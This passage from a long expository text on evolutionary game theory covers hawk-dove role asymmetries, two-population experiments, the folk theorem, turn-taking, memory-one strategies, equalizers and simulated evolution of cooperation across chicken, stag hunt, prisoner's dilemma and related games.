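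If fitness in the example chicken game is 1 plus the payoff, then k is about 0.049, and doubling the population from 100 to 200 makes the takeover time about 200 times as long. Doubling it again, to 400, multiplies the time by about 28,000. Without selection, each doubling would multiply the time by only about four.

Antal and Scheuring examined games with S = 4, T = 3 and P = 1 and let R approach 3. A rare defector then has almost no advantage over the cooperators around it, so selection does little to prevent the loss of defectors. The time until one strategy takes over grows exponentially only in larger populations, and in small ones a takeover can even be faster than it would be without selection.

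*Fixation in large populations* (2014) shows that, if selection is weak but still outweighs chance, each type has a substantial probability of taking over only when q\* is close to one-half. Otherwise the type that is rarer in the mixture almost always disappears. In leader and hero, defectors are the rarer type, and losing them would lower the average payoff from 1.2 to 1. A single new defector would then earn more than the cooperators around it and could start the mixture again.

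### Owners and intruders

All of this assumes that the players cannot tell their roles apart. Maynard Smith and Parker considered the case in which every contest has a visible asymmetry, such as one animal having found the resource first. Even if the asymmetry does not affect the payoffs or the chance of winning a fight, both animals can notice it, so a strategy can specify one action for owners and another for intruders.

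Maynard Smith (1982), in *Asymmetric games*, calls one such strategy "Bourgeois": play hawk as the owner and dove as the intruder. In the terms used here, owners defect and intruders cooperate. Suppose that everyone in the example chicken game follows this rule and that each individual is the owner in half of its meetings. These are the average payoffs of a rare individual with some other rule:

| Rule | As owner | As intruder | Average |
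|---|---|---|---|
| Bourgeois | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Always defect | 1.4 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Toss a coin | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Opposite rule (owner cooperates, intruder defects) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Bourgeois earns the most, so it is an ESS. The old mixture is no longer an ESS because it fails the second condition. In a population of coin-tossers, a rare Bourgeois individual earns 0.7 from them, the same as they earn from each other. But a Bourgeois individual earns 0.9 from another Bourgeois, while a coin-tosser earns only 0.7 from one, so Bourgeois can spread.

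This result also holds in games other than chicken. *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts* (Selten 1988, a reprint of a 1980 paper) proved that an ESS contains no randomising if two opponents always have different roles, even if they are unsure of each other's role. Without roles, a mixture is stable because a mutant that defects too often sometimes meets others like itself and does worse. A mutant that defects more often only as an owner never meets another owner, so selection does not correct its behaviour. Geritz (2011) gives a short proof along these lines.

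With roles, every pair consists of one cooperator and one defector. The average payoff rises from 0.7 to 0.9 in chicken and from 1.2 to 1.75 in leader and hero. Universal cooperation in chicken would give a higher average payoff of 1, but it would not last because both owners and intruders would gain by defecting.

#### Which role should give way?

The opposite rule, under which the owner retreats, passes the same test. When everyone else follows it, a player who also follows it earns 0.9, while one who plays Bourgeois earns 0.5. In *The Dynamics of Asymmetric Games*, Gaunersdorfer, Hofbauer and Sigmund (1989) modelled a population in which each individual is sometimes the owner and sometimes the intruder. In a contest of this kind, the population ends up following one of the two rules from almost every starting point, and the mixed states between them are unstable.

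The choice is less arbitrary if owners tend to win fights or have more to lose. If owners win 70% of fights between two hawks, the formulas of Gaunersdorfer and colleagues imply that the opposite rule is stable only if the harm from an injury is more than 2.3 times the territory's value to the owner. Otherwise an owner gains by fighting back. Bourgeois requires only that the harm be more than 0.43 times the territory's value to the intruder.

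Maynard Smith and Parker call a rule "paradoxical" if the contestant with less to gain, or the weaker one, wins. In a contest of endurance where the owner had more to gain, they found that both the paradoxical rule and the rule favouring owners are stable once established, but that a population that ignored roles would evolve towards the rule favouring owners. Paradoxical rules are still possible in nature. In one species of spider, the occupant leaves when an intruder arrives.

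Grafen, an Oxford zoologist, objected that some individuals may have no reason to respect such a rule. If ownership changes often, an intruder that retreats today may be the owner tomorrow, but an individual that is always in the losing role has no such prospect. If winning contests is also the main way to reproduce, that individual gains almost nothing by giving way and has little to lose by fighting. For it, S is no longer clearly above P, so the game is no longer chicken. The objection applies most to lasting differences such as size, and least to roles that individuals exchange often.

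A cue can also give players a slightly higher average payoff than they get when every pair is split into a cooperator and a defector. *Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* proves that, if roles don't affect payoffs, the stable outcomes are the game's strict and symmetric correlated equilibria. In such an equilibrium, an outside signal suggests an action to each player, and a player would lose by ignoring it. In the example chicken game, the signal could suggest cooperation to both players in 30% of meetings and different actions in the other 70%. When a player is told to cooperate, the chance that the partner will also cooperate is only 46%, so cooperating is the better reply. The average payoff is 0.93, compared with 0.9 when every pair is split. If the signal suggested cooperation to both players in more than a third of meetings, defecting would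 become the better reply for a player told to cooperate.

### Hawks and doves in one population or two

Roles are permanent if the players come from two separate populations and each individual meets only members of the other. The replicator equation then has a separate share of cooperators for each population, and whether one share rises or falls depends on the other. Suppose that in the chicken game 51% of population A and 49% of population B cooperate. Members of A meet slightly more defectors than cooperators, so cooperating gives them a higher payoff and their share of cooperators rises. Members of B meet slightly more cooperators than defectors, so their share of cooperators falls. The difference grows until everyone in A cooperates and everyone in B defects.

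In chicken, the cooperating population then earns 0.4 per meeting, less than the 0.7 its members would earn in a single mixed population, while the defecting population earns 1.4. In leader and hero, both populations gain from being separate, since even the worse-off one earns 1.5 instead of 1.2.

Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, tested both predictions with students at the University of California, Santa Cruz. They ran eight sessions, seven with 12 subjects and one with 10. Two doves earned 9 points each, and two hawks earned 0. When a hawk met a dove, the hawk earned 15 and the dove earned 3. Dividing these payoffs by 9 so that R is 1 gives the chicken game at (1/3, 5/3), where the stable share of doves is one-third and the average payoff is 5/9, or 0.56.

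Each session had 20 two-minute periods, and subjects could switch between the two actions at any time. In the one-population periods, each subject played all the others at once and earned the average payoff. In the two-population periods, each played only the subjects in the other half of the group. Half the sessions began with ten one-population periods, and the rest began with ten two-population periods. The instructions described both arrangements, but the subjects never knew which one was in use.

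With one population, the share of hawks reached two-thirds within a few seconds and stayed near it. Average earnings at the end of a period were 55% of what two doves would earn, almost exactly as predicted. With two populations, the results moved towards the predicted separation but did not reach it:

| At the end of a period | One population: predicted | One population: observed | Two populations: predicted | Two populations: observed |
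|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two groups' shares of hawks | 0.21 | 0.23 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Average earnings as a share of the maximum | 56% | 55% | 100% | 77% |

(Chance alone explains the predicted difference of 0.21 with one population, because the comparison always puts the group with more hawks first.)

The separation is striking because it left many subjects with low earnings. At the predicted endpoint, half earn 3 points and the other half 15, whereas everyone earns about 5 in the mixture. The subjects also could not have agreed to separate, since they did not know there were two groups. Earlier experiments had found much weaker effects. In one with 10 to 16 rounds per game, two-population groups came within one player of full separation in only 14% of cases. Oprea and colleagues attribute their clearer results to continuous play, which gave behaviour more time to settle.

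Each period began with randomly assigned actions, so the experiment could also show how starting conditions affect which group becomes the hawks. In some periods, the random assignment made more than two-thirds of one group hawks and fewer than two-thirds of the other. If the group with more hawks had also been the more hawkish one at the end of the previous period, it ended up more hawkish again about 90% of the time. If it had been the less hawkish one, the two groups were about equally likely to become the hawks.

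The theory does not fit one part of the data well. Even in the later two-population periods, the share of hawks jumped to two-thirds or more before declining. Oprea and colleagues suggest that the groups may have been in a kind of vendetta, which faded as fighting proved costly.

The individual data also help distinguish fixed types from randomisers. In the one-population periods, many subjects specialised: some mostly played hawk and others mostly played dove. At any moment, only about 60% were using the action that paid more, but the two payoffs were so close that choosing the worse action made almost no difference to a subject's payoff. With two populations, the better action had a clearer advantage, and about 80% used it.

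Many real situations lie between these two arrangements, because people meet members of their own group as well as outsiders. Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann, in *Equilibrium selection with coupled populations in hawk-dove games*, varied the share of meetings that take place between groups and found three patterns of behaviour. With the payoffs used by Oprea and colleagues, both groups keep the two-thirds mixture as long as fewer than half of all meetings are between groups. When the share is between half and two-thirds, one group becomes all hawks while the other remains mixed. Above two-thirds, the groups separate completely. A continuous-time experiment largely confirmed these predictions, although the groups began to separate only at a higher share than predicted.

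## Which outcomes become stable when the same two players meet again and again?

Players who expect to meet again can base each action on what their partner did before. This stabilizes many patterns of play that would be unstable between strangers. Which patterns become stable depends on how likely the pair is to meet again and on how little a player would earn against a partner determined to punish them.

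### The chance of another round

If the interest rate is zero, the discount factor δ equals the continuation probability, which is the chance that the pair plays another round. The pair then expects to play 1/(1 - δ) rounds in total. A player who earns x in every round expects a total of x/(1 - δ), so multiplying a total by 1 - δ gives a per-round average that we can compare with R, S, T and P.

The open end matters because a known last round unravels both cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and the drivers' turn-taking on the motorway. With a constant δ, the players never know that a round is the last, and they face the same prospect of future play in every round.

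### What a player can guarantee

A player's security level is the average payoff that the player can guarantee whatever the partner does. In these games it equals the lowest payoff that a hostile partner can force on the player. To find it, let the partner cooperate at random with probability q. The player's best reply then earns the larger of

qR + (1 - q)S and qT + (1 - q)P,

and a hostile partner chooses the q that makes this larger number as small as possible. With R = 1 and P = 0, the six example games give:

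| Game | Security level | Formula | How the player guarantees it | How the partner enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 | P | Always defect | Always defect |
| Stag hunt | 0 | P | Always defect | Always defect |
| Chicken | 0.4 | S | Always cooperate | Always defect |
| Harmony | 0.4 | Lower of R and S | Always cooperate | Always defect |
| Leader | 1.2 | ST / (S + T - 1) | Cooperate at random in 80% of rounds | Cooperate at random in 60% of rounds |
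| Hero | 1.2 | ST / (S + T - 1) | Cooperate at random in 60% of rounds | Cooperate at random in 80% of rounds |

The stag hunt formula holds when T is at least P. If T is below P, as in the assurance order, a hostile partner can do more harm by sometimes cooperating, so the leader formula applies. In the game at (-1, -0.5), for example, the security level is -0.2.

In leader and hero, both sides have to randomise. In leader, a player who always cooperates can be sure of only 1, because the partner may always cooperate too. A partner who punishes with a single fixed action cannot push the player below 1.5. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (Roemheld, 2013) covers only fixed actions. Its levels match those in the table for the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken, where randomising makes no difference.

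### The folk theorem

In the long run, a pair's average payoffs are a weighted mix of the payoffs from the four possible outcomes. According to the folk theorem, any such mix that gives each player more than their security level is the result of some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, if δ is close enough to 1. No equilibrium can give a player less than their security level, because the player could switch to the strategy that guarantees it. The theorem got its name because game theorists knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it.

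In the proof, both players follow a pattern that produces the desired averages. If one deviates, the other holds the deviator to the security level in all later rounds. The deviator gains a limited amount once and loses something in every round that follows, so the total loss exceeds the gain when δ is high enough.

This proof leaves open whether the punisher would want to carry out the threat. In the harmony game, a player who punishes by always defecting earns 0.5 against a partner who cooperates, and could earn 1 by cooperating instead. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if the players would want to carry out every threat in it. One way to achieve this, which James Friedman found in the 1970s, is to respond to a deviation by playing an equilibrium of the single game from then on. It works only for outcomes that both players prefer to that equilibrium.

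Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that this restriction is unnecessary with two players. After any deviation, both players punish each other for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the original pattern. If either player stops punishing early, the punishment starts again. Each player therefore accepts the punishment and carries out their part in it, because this is the quickest way back to the better payoffs. The result can fail with three or more players.

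### What repetition adds in each class

In the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, the folk theorem allows constant mutual cooperation as an equilibrium, since its payoff of 1 is above the security levels of 0 and 0.4. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of either game when strangers play it once. Repetition also allows much worse outcomes. Two chicken players could settle into an equilibrium where each gets 0.5, less than the 0.7 that strangers average in the mixed equilibrium.

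Mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium in a stag hunt, so repetition can only add outcomes that are worse. In the example game, any average payoff between 0 and 1 becomes possible. A pair could cooperate in odd rounds and defect in even ones, for an average of 0.5, and neither player would gain by deviating in any round. In the game at (-1, -0.5), where the security level is negative, a pair can even do worse than if both always defected.

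The harmony game is more surprising, because cooperation is dominant in a single meeting, yet repetition can sustain regular defection. Suppose that both players cooperate in the first round, and afterwards cooperate only if both defected in the previous round. They then alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and average about 0.5 per round. In a round of mutual defection, a player could earn 0.4 instead of 0 by cooperating, but the partner would then defect again, postponing the next round of mutual cooperation. This delay reduces the player's discounted payoff by δ/(1 + δ), which is at least 0.4 if δ is at least two-thirds. The strategies then form a subgame-perfect equilibrium. This is the simplest case of Fudenberg and Maskin's construction, with a punishment that lasts one round.

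Repetition can make players worse off than mutual cooperation would only in harmony games with S below R. In the motorway game at (2, 0.5), each driver can guarantee 1, the payoff from mutual cooperation, by always taking the motorway, so repetition cannot make either of them worse off.

In leader and hero, repetition cannot sustain constant mutual cooperation for any δ, however patient the players are. In leader, a player who cooperates at random in 80% of rounds averages 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 against a cooperator and 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 against a defector. Even under the harshest punishment, the player can therefore get more than the 1 per round that constant mutual cooperation gives.

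### How long must a relationship last for threats to work?

The folk theorem says only that some δ below 1 is high enough. For a particular threat, one can calculate the exact threshold.

In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose that each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. Game theorists call this rule grim trigger. A player who keeps cooperating averages R. One who defects earns T once and P in every later round, for an average of (1 - δ)T + δP. Cooperating is at least as good if

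δ ≥ (T - R) / (T - P) = 0.4 / 1.4 = 0.29.

In chicken, the same threat is weaker because the punished player can fall back on cooperating, which pays S. The condition becomes

δ ≥ (T - R) / (T - S) = 0.4 / 1 = 0.40.

Full cooperation does not require a long relationship in either game. The thresholds correspond to an expected 1.4 rounds in the prisoner's dilemma and 1.7 in chicken. It requires a longer relationship in chicken even though T is the same and chicken is the milder game for strangers. Raising S makes the difference larger. At (0.9, 1.4), the threshold is 0.8, and it approaches 1 as S approaches R. Once S exceeds R, the game is leader or hero, and no threat is enough to sustain full cooperation.

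The punishment also differs. In the prisoner's dilemma both players defect and both earn 0. If both chicken players defected forever, each would gain by giving in, so the punishment falls only on the deviator, who cooperates from then on while the partner defects. This is an equilibrium of the single game in every round, and the punisher earns 1.4 per round, more than before the offence. Dilip Abreu showed that players never need any threat other than moving to the equilibrium that is worst for whoever deviated. If the pair returned instead to the mixed equilibrium, which punishes both players equally, the deviator would still average 0.7, and the threshold would rise to 0.4/0.7 = 0.57.

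### When the players know the last round

A fixed, known number of rounds rules out cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but not in chicken. In three rounds of the example game, the players can agree to cooperate in the first and take turns defecting in the second and third. If one of them defects in the first round, that player has to cooperate in both remaining rounds while the partner defects. Keeping the agreement earns a player 1 + 0.4 + 1.4 = 2.8, while breaking it earns 1.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 2.2. The threat is credible because the planned outcome of each of the last two rounds, with or without the punishment, is an equilibrium of a single meeting. With more rounds, the pair can cooperate in all but the last two. Fudenberg and Maskin credit Jean-Pierre Benoit and Vijay Krishna, and also Friedman, with showing that games with several equilibria can work this way.

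In the harmony game, cooperation is easier to sustain when both players know which round is the last. Both cooperate in that round whatever happened before, so in the round before it neither can credibly threaten to punish the other later. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, which rules out the equilibria in which players defect.

A little doubt about the partner can bring cooperation back even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player thinks there is a 1% chance that the partner is someone who cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good, whatever the payoffs. By Fudenberg and Maskin's argument, even two players who care only about their own payoffs then cooperate as long as at least 240 rounds remain. They also proved that equally small doubts of other kinds can support any other outcome the folk theorem allows. Doubt can therefore explain how cooperation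 survives when players know which round is last, but not why they would cooperate rather than do something else.

### Taking turns

In leader and hero, a pair does best by alternating, and this needs no threat to sustain it. In leader, a player who defects when it is their turn to cooperate gets 0 instead of 1.5, and one who cooperates when it is their turn to defect gets 1 instead of 2. Every round is an equilibrium of the single game, so alternation is stable for any δ, even with a known last round. Alternation is stable in chicken for the same reason, but it averages only 0.9 with the example payoffs, and a pair that can sustain mutual cooperation does better.

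Turn-taking needs a threat if one action is dominant. On the motorway, the driver who is due on the side road earns 0.5 and could earn 1 by taking the motorway as well. If any breach means that both drivers take the motorway from then on, keeping to the rota is at least as good as breaking it when 0.5 + 2δ ≥ 1 + δ, or δ ≥ 0.5. Lau and Mui (2011) derive this threshold for a group of games in *Using turn taking to achieve intertemporal cooperation and symmetry*. One of their examples is a pair of fishermen with a good spot and a bad one, who share the catch if they choose the same spot. Fishermen in Turkey do rotate their spots.

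The prisoner's dilemma at (-0.2, 2.6), in which alternation yields a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation, belongs to the same group. Alternation there requires δ ≥ 0.08, while constant cooperation sustained by the threat of permanent defection requires δ ≥ 0.62.

#### Who goes first?

Before they can take turns, the players have to settle who gets the better outcome first. If they cannot talk and nothing distinguishes them, both may claim it or both may give way. Lau and Mui study a simple solution in which each player chooses at random, with fixed probabilities, until the two happen to choose different actions. Each then copies the other's previous action, which produces alternation. If either player breaks the pattern, both go back to choosing at random.

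They prove that, in anti-coordination games where alternation is the best pattern, exactly one set of probabilities makes this an equilibrium, whatever the value of δ. With δ = 0.95, players of the leader game defect with probability 0.42 until their actions differ, which takes 2.05 rounds on average, counting the round in which it happens. Tossing a fair coin would take two. Starting with these random choices lowers the average payoff from 1.75 to about 1.70. In hero, where the cooperator gets the higher payoff when actions differ, players cooperate with probability 0.64 and need 2.16 rounds.

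When the gap between the good turn and the bad turn is wider, both players insist more on going first. This lengthens the search in games with a dominant action, but it can shorten it in some chicken games. If mutual defection is very bad for both players, they begin by defecting less than half the time. A wider gap then brings the probability of defection closer to one-half, where two independent choices are most likely to differ.

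### Strategies that remember one round

Grim trigger responds to everything the partner has ever done, but much simpler rules can sustain cooperation too. A memory-one strategy consists of an opening move and four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Two of them have become standard examples:

| Strategy | After both cooperated | After cooperating with a defector | After defecting on a cooperator | After both defected |
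|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last action. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last action if it received one of the two higher payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, and otherwise switches, so it cooperates whenever both players chose the same action in the previous round.

The two rules handle mistakes differently. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they then keep taking turns defecting. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* notes that, with repeated errors, their long-run payoff falls to that of two players who choose at random. In the example prisoner's dilemma, this is 0.35. Two players who use win-stay, lose-shift both defect once after the accident and then cooperate again. But against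 someone who always defects, a player using this rule cooperates every other round and averages -0.5.

In leader, the same exchange of defections would benefit two tit-for-tat players. An accidental defection would move them from constant cooperation, worth 1, to alternation, worth 1.75. The copying rule in Lau and Mui's turn-taking phase is tit-for-tat.

#### Does a longer memory help?

William Press and Freeman Dyson proved in 2012 that, in a game without a fixed end, a player with a longer memory has no advantage over one who remembers only the last round. The player with the shorter memory reacts only to the last outcome, so any more elaborate pattern in the partner's behaviour goes unnoticed. Roemheld explains that, for every long-memory strategy, some memory-one strategy would have produced the same frequencies of outcomes, even if nobody could have known in advance which one. *The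 collapse of cooperation in evolving games* (2014) uses this to extend its results on memory-one strategies to opponents with any memory.

*Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2026) points out that every memory-one strategy has a best reply among the deterministic memory-one strategies, of which there are only 16 here. This makes equilibria much easier to check, because a strategy is an equilibrium if none of those 16 earns more against it than it earns against itself.

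For reactive strategies, which depend only on the partner's last action, checking the payoffs from constant cooperation and constant defection can be enough to identify an equilibrium. Suppose fully patient players play the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. A player who always cooperates after cooperation, and cooperates with probability g after defection, gives a constant cooperator an average of 2 per round and a constant defector 3g. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium if g is at most two-thirds, so it can be stable even when players forgive most defections. Lesigang and colleagues prove that their method finds every reactive equilibrium in additive games, in which each player's action has the same effect on payoffs whatever the other does.

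### Equalizers

At exactly g = 2/3, the partner's average payoff is 2 whether it always cooperates, always defects or does anything in between. A rule that fixes the partner's average payoff in this way is called an equalizer. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund described such strategies in 1997, and Press and Dyson later rediscovered them as part of a larger family.

Equalizers also exist outside the donation game. In the example chicken game with very patient players, one equalizer is a forgiving version of win-stay, lose-shift. It always cooperates after a round in which both players did the same thing, and cooperates with probability 0.6 after a round in which they differed. A partner who always cooperates earns 1 per round. Against a partner who always defects, the equalizer cooperates in five-sevenths of rounds in the long run, so the partner earns an average of 5/7 × 1.4 = 1 per round.

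Roemheld shows that an equalizer can set the partner's payoff at any level from the higher of S and P up to the lower of R and T. This range runs from 0 to 1 in the example prisoner's dilemma and from 0.4 to 1 in chicken, so in both games an equalizer can give the partner the payoff of mutual cooperation. The range ends at 0.5 in the stag hunt because a partner who always defects never earns more than T. Leader and hero have no such range because S is above R.

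If everyone uses an equalizer that pays R and cooperates as long as the partner does, mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, because no deviation changes the deviator's payoff. The lowest δ at which different rules sustain cooperation can now be compared:

| Rule | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent punishment of the deviator | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.40 | 0.40 |
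| Best equalizer | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Tit-for-tat does badly in chicken because it forgives defection too easily. A player can defect for 1.4, accept 0.4 in the next round and then return to mutual cooperation, which yields more than cooperating in both rounds unless δ is at least two-thirds. At δ = 0.40, the chicken equalizer is win-stay, lose-shift, and the equalizer becomes more forgiving as δ rises.

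### Direct and indirect reciprocity

All of these rules rely on direct reciprocity, in which players respond to how their partner treated them. Under indirect reciprocity, they also respond to how their partner treated others. Hübner and colleagues proved that either kind of reciprocity, or any mixture of the two, can sustain full cooperation as a Nash equilibrium in every game that meets their four conditions for a social dilemma (R > P, R > S, T > P and T > S).

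In their model, two members of a population of n players meet at random in each round while the rest look on. Observers sometimes mistake one action for the other. Each player uses a memory-one strategy, which under indirect reciprocity refers to the partner's last meeting with anyone, including what the other person in that meeting did. If T is below R, as in the stag hunt and the example harmony game, always cooperating is enough. For the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, Hübner and colleagues construct an equalizer that pays R. Without errors, such an equalizer exists if the chance that the same two players meet again is at least

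δ = 1 / [1 + k(R - M)/L],

where M is the higher of P and S, and L is the larger of the two gaps between T and R and between P and S. The number k is 1 if players use only their own experience and n - 1 if they give everyone's experience equal weight.

In a population of 50, purely indirect reciprocity lowers the threshold from 0.50 to 0.02 in the example prisoner's dilemma and from 0.40 to 0.013 in chicken. A player who defects once will face many partners who saw it, so cooperation can be stable even if the same two people hardly ever meet again. Mistakes weaken this advantage. The proof requires mistakes to be rare, and in some games direct reciprocity can sustain cooperation at an error rate where indirect reciprocity cannot.

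Earlier work on indirect reciprocity mostly used the donation game, where reactive strategies are enough. Hübner and colleagues show that the donation game is a special case. If the game is not additive, observers make mistakes and players give any weight to what happens between others, the only reactive equilibria are those in which players ignore the past. None of the six example games is additive, so indirect reciprocity in them requires players to know what a defector's partner did as well as that the defector defected.

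Hübner and colleagues also simulated populations in which 49 players used the calculated equalizer and the last one used one of 100 randomly generated strategies. All 100 strategies earned the same payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, and the same was true in the stag hunt and chicken. The proof of equilibrium relies on this equality, because it means that no player can gain by deviating. But a deviator doesn't lose anything either, so the equalizer is not evolutionarily stable, and other strategies can spread through the population by chance.

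## Which of these repeated-play outcomes do evolving populations reach?

The folk theorem allows so many equilibria that it is little help in predicting which one a population will reach, and some may never arise in practice. The simulated populations in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, for instance, spent less than 0.01% of their time using equalizers. To see which outcomes arise, researchers model individuals who play the repeated game with random partners and then copy the strategies of those who earn more.

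### How two strategies produce a payoff

Such a model needs the payoff of every strategy against every other. For memory-one strategies, one can calculate these payoffs from the probability that each outcome of one round leads to each outcome of the next. Suppose that after some outcome the player cooperates with probability p and the partner with probability q. In the next round, both cooperate with probability pq, only the player with probability p(1 - q), only the partner with probability (1 - p)q, and neither with probability (1 - p)(1 - q).

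A process whose next state depends only on its current state is a Markov chain. Here the chain has four states, and the probabilities of moving between them form a four-by-four matrix M. In the long run, the outcomes occur with frequencies v that satisfy v = vM, and the player's average payoff is

v_CC R + v_CD S + v_DC T + v_DD P,

where the first letter of each pair is the player's own action.

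Most models assume that players sometimes make mistakes. Any outcome can then follow any other, so how often each outcome occurs in the long run does not depend on how the game began. In the example prisoner's dilemma, if each player takes the wrong action 1% of the time, two players who use win-stay, lose-shift both cooperate in 96% of rounds and earn an average payoff of 0.96. Two players who cooperate only after mutual cooperation (the memory-one version of grim trigger) both cooperate in 0.5% of rounds and earn about 0.01 on average. After a single mistake, they can return to mutual cooperation only if both make a mistake in the same round.

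### Four strategies in repeated chicken

With only a few strategies, the replicator equation can be solved for every starting point. In *Global Convergence for Replicator Dynamics of Repeated Snowdrift Games*, Ramazi and Cao (2019) did this for chicken played for a fixed number of rounds, in a population of unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors, tit-for-tat players and "suspicious" tit-for-tat players, who begin by defecting. They proved that the population always settles at a rest point and never cycles.

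Adding the two conditional strategies to a population that has only the unconditional ones raises the share of cooperators. In ten rounds of the example chicken game, a population of tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators always cooperates, and neither kind of defector can invade it as long as unconditional cooperators make up less than 68%. Without the conditional strategies, only half the population would cooperate, as among strangers. Ramazi and Cao also found that unconditional cooperators are the only type that, whatever the payoffs, can survive from some starting points.

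This analysis covers only the four strategies chosen in advance. Another strategy might invade the final population, but the model has no mutation that could introduce one.

### Testing every possible invasion

Martinez-Vaquero, Cuesta and Sánchez (2012), in *Generosity Pays in the Presence of Direct Reciprocity*, tested a larger set of strategies across all classes of games. They used the 16 memory-one strategies that always give the same response to the same outcome, except for a 1% error rate. Pairs play infinitely many rounds. In a population of 1,000, one random individual at a time compares its payoff with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability

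(1 + D/w) / 2,

where D is the other's lead in payoff and w is the largest possible lead.

They started with 16 populations that each used a single strategy. They replaced 1% of each population with players of another strategy, let the population settle, and repeated this 100 times for each pairing. The newcomers died out, took over, or coexisted with the original strategy. They then tested the mixed populations in the same way until no new mixtures appeared. These changes form another Markov chain, whose states are whole populations. It ends in a population that no newcomer can change, or in a group of populations that keep replacing one another.

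The table gives some of their results. Each percentage is the chance of reaching that end state, averaged over the starting populations that are not end states themselves.

| Game | (S, T) | End states |
|---|---|---|
| Harmony | (0.5, 0.5) | Always cooperate 78%; win-stay, lose-shift 22% |
| Stag hunt | (-0.5, 0.5) | Always cooperate 55%; win-stay, lose-shift 32%; cooperate only after mutual defection 13% |
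| Stag hunt | (-1.5, 0.5) | Grim trigger 53%; win-stay, lose-shift 21%; always cooperate 17%; cooperate only after mutual defection 9% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | (-0.5, 1.5) | Win-stay, lose-shift 100% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | (-0.5, 2) | Endless cycle through nearly all strategies |
| Chicken | (0.25, 1.25) | Win-stay, lose-shift 100% |
| Chicken | (0.75, 1.75) | Mixture that holds roles 57%; mixture that swaps roles 43% |
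| Leader | (1.5, 2.5) | Mixture that holds roles 74%; mixture that swaps roles 26% |
| Hero | (1.75, 1.25) | One strategy that holds roles 73%; mixture that swaps roles 27% |

#### Harmony and the stag hunt

Populations playing harmony games usually evolve unconditional cooperation. This was the only end state in games with S well above R. In the other harmony games, most populations that did not reach it used win-stay, lose-shift, which also cooperates with itself. None of the harmony games tested had S + T above 2R, so these results do not cover games like the motorway game, where taking turns is better than mutual cooperation.

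The strategy that cooperates only after mutual defection averages only about 0.5 against itself. Unconditional cooperators still cannot invade it if S is below 0.5, because it defects against them in every round and leaves them with S. Consistent with this, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues found this end state in all their stag hunts and in the harmony games with S = 0.25, but in no harmony game with a higher S. Repetition can thus trap a population in regular defection even in a harmony game, though this happened in less than a tenth of cases.

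The final outcome in a stag hunt depends on which strategies arrived first. Populations ended up cooperating in 87% of cases at (-0.5, 0.5), but in only 38% at (-1.5, 0.5), where a player who cooperates with a defector loses more. Most populations in the second game ended up with grim trigger, whose users defect almost all the time because of errors. Some of the rarer end states in other stag hunts were artefacts of the method. With only 100 runs, an invasion that succeeds less than 1% of the time can look impossible, and Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues found that such end states disappeared when they increased the precision.

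#### The prisoner's dilemma

Win-stay, lose-shift was the only end state in every prisoner's dilemma tested with T below 2. The limit is 2 because a win-stay, lose-shift player cooperates every other round against an unconditional defector, so the defector averages T/2 per round. This exceeds the 1 per round that win-stay, lose-shift players earn from each other only if T is above 2.

At (-0.5, 2), no strategy lasts. The population spends 49% of its time with grim trigger and 20% with unconditional defection. It typically cycles from defection to tit-for-tat or a similar strategy, then to win-stay, lose-shift, then to grim trigger and eventually back to defection. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used the same payoffs in the computer tournaments that made tit-for-tat famous. His tournaments scored a fixed list of entries against one another, whereas here every successful strategy has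 to withstand new ones.

#### Holding and swapping roles

When S + T is above 2R, a pair can reach the highest average payoff either by keeping the roles of cooperator and defector or by swapping them every round. After a round in which one player cooperated and the other defected, a player who keeps roles repeats its last move, while a player who swaps changes it.

Most of the end states in these games are mixtures of strategies because two players with the same strategy have trouble taking different actions. If both defect, for example, they respond in the same way, and only an error can make their actions differ. With fixed responses, such a pair ends up in different roles only half the time. Two players who respond differently to mutual defection take different actions immediately. Players with the rarer strategy meet more partners who respond differently from them, and this keeps both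 strategies in the population.

In the game at (1.5, 2.5), 71% of the role-holding mixture respond to mutual defection by defecting again, and 29% respond by cooperating. When the two types meet, the second type gives way and keeps the worse role. Under the four-state chain, this population's average payoff is about 1.4. The role-swapping mixture averages about 1.7, closer to the maximum of 2, because its members separate more often.

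Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues found that about three-quarters of cases in leader and hero games ended with players keeping fixed roles. For these games, that result does not support their conclusion that only turn-taking can prevail in the end.

They also calculated what happens if chance has enough time to eliminate all but one strategy, as it can in a small population with very rare mutation. The mixtures disappear and a single strategy that swaps or holds roles takes over. Its users play different actions from each other only half the time.

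### Which strategies can resist any mutant?

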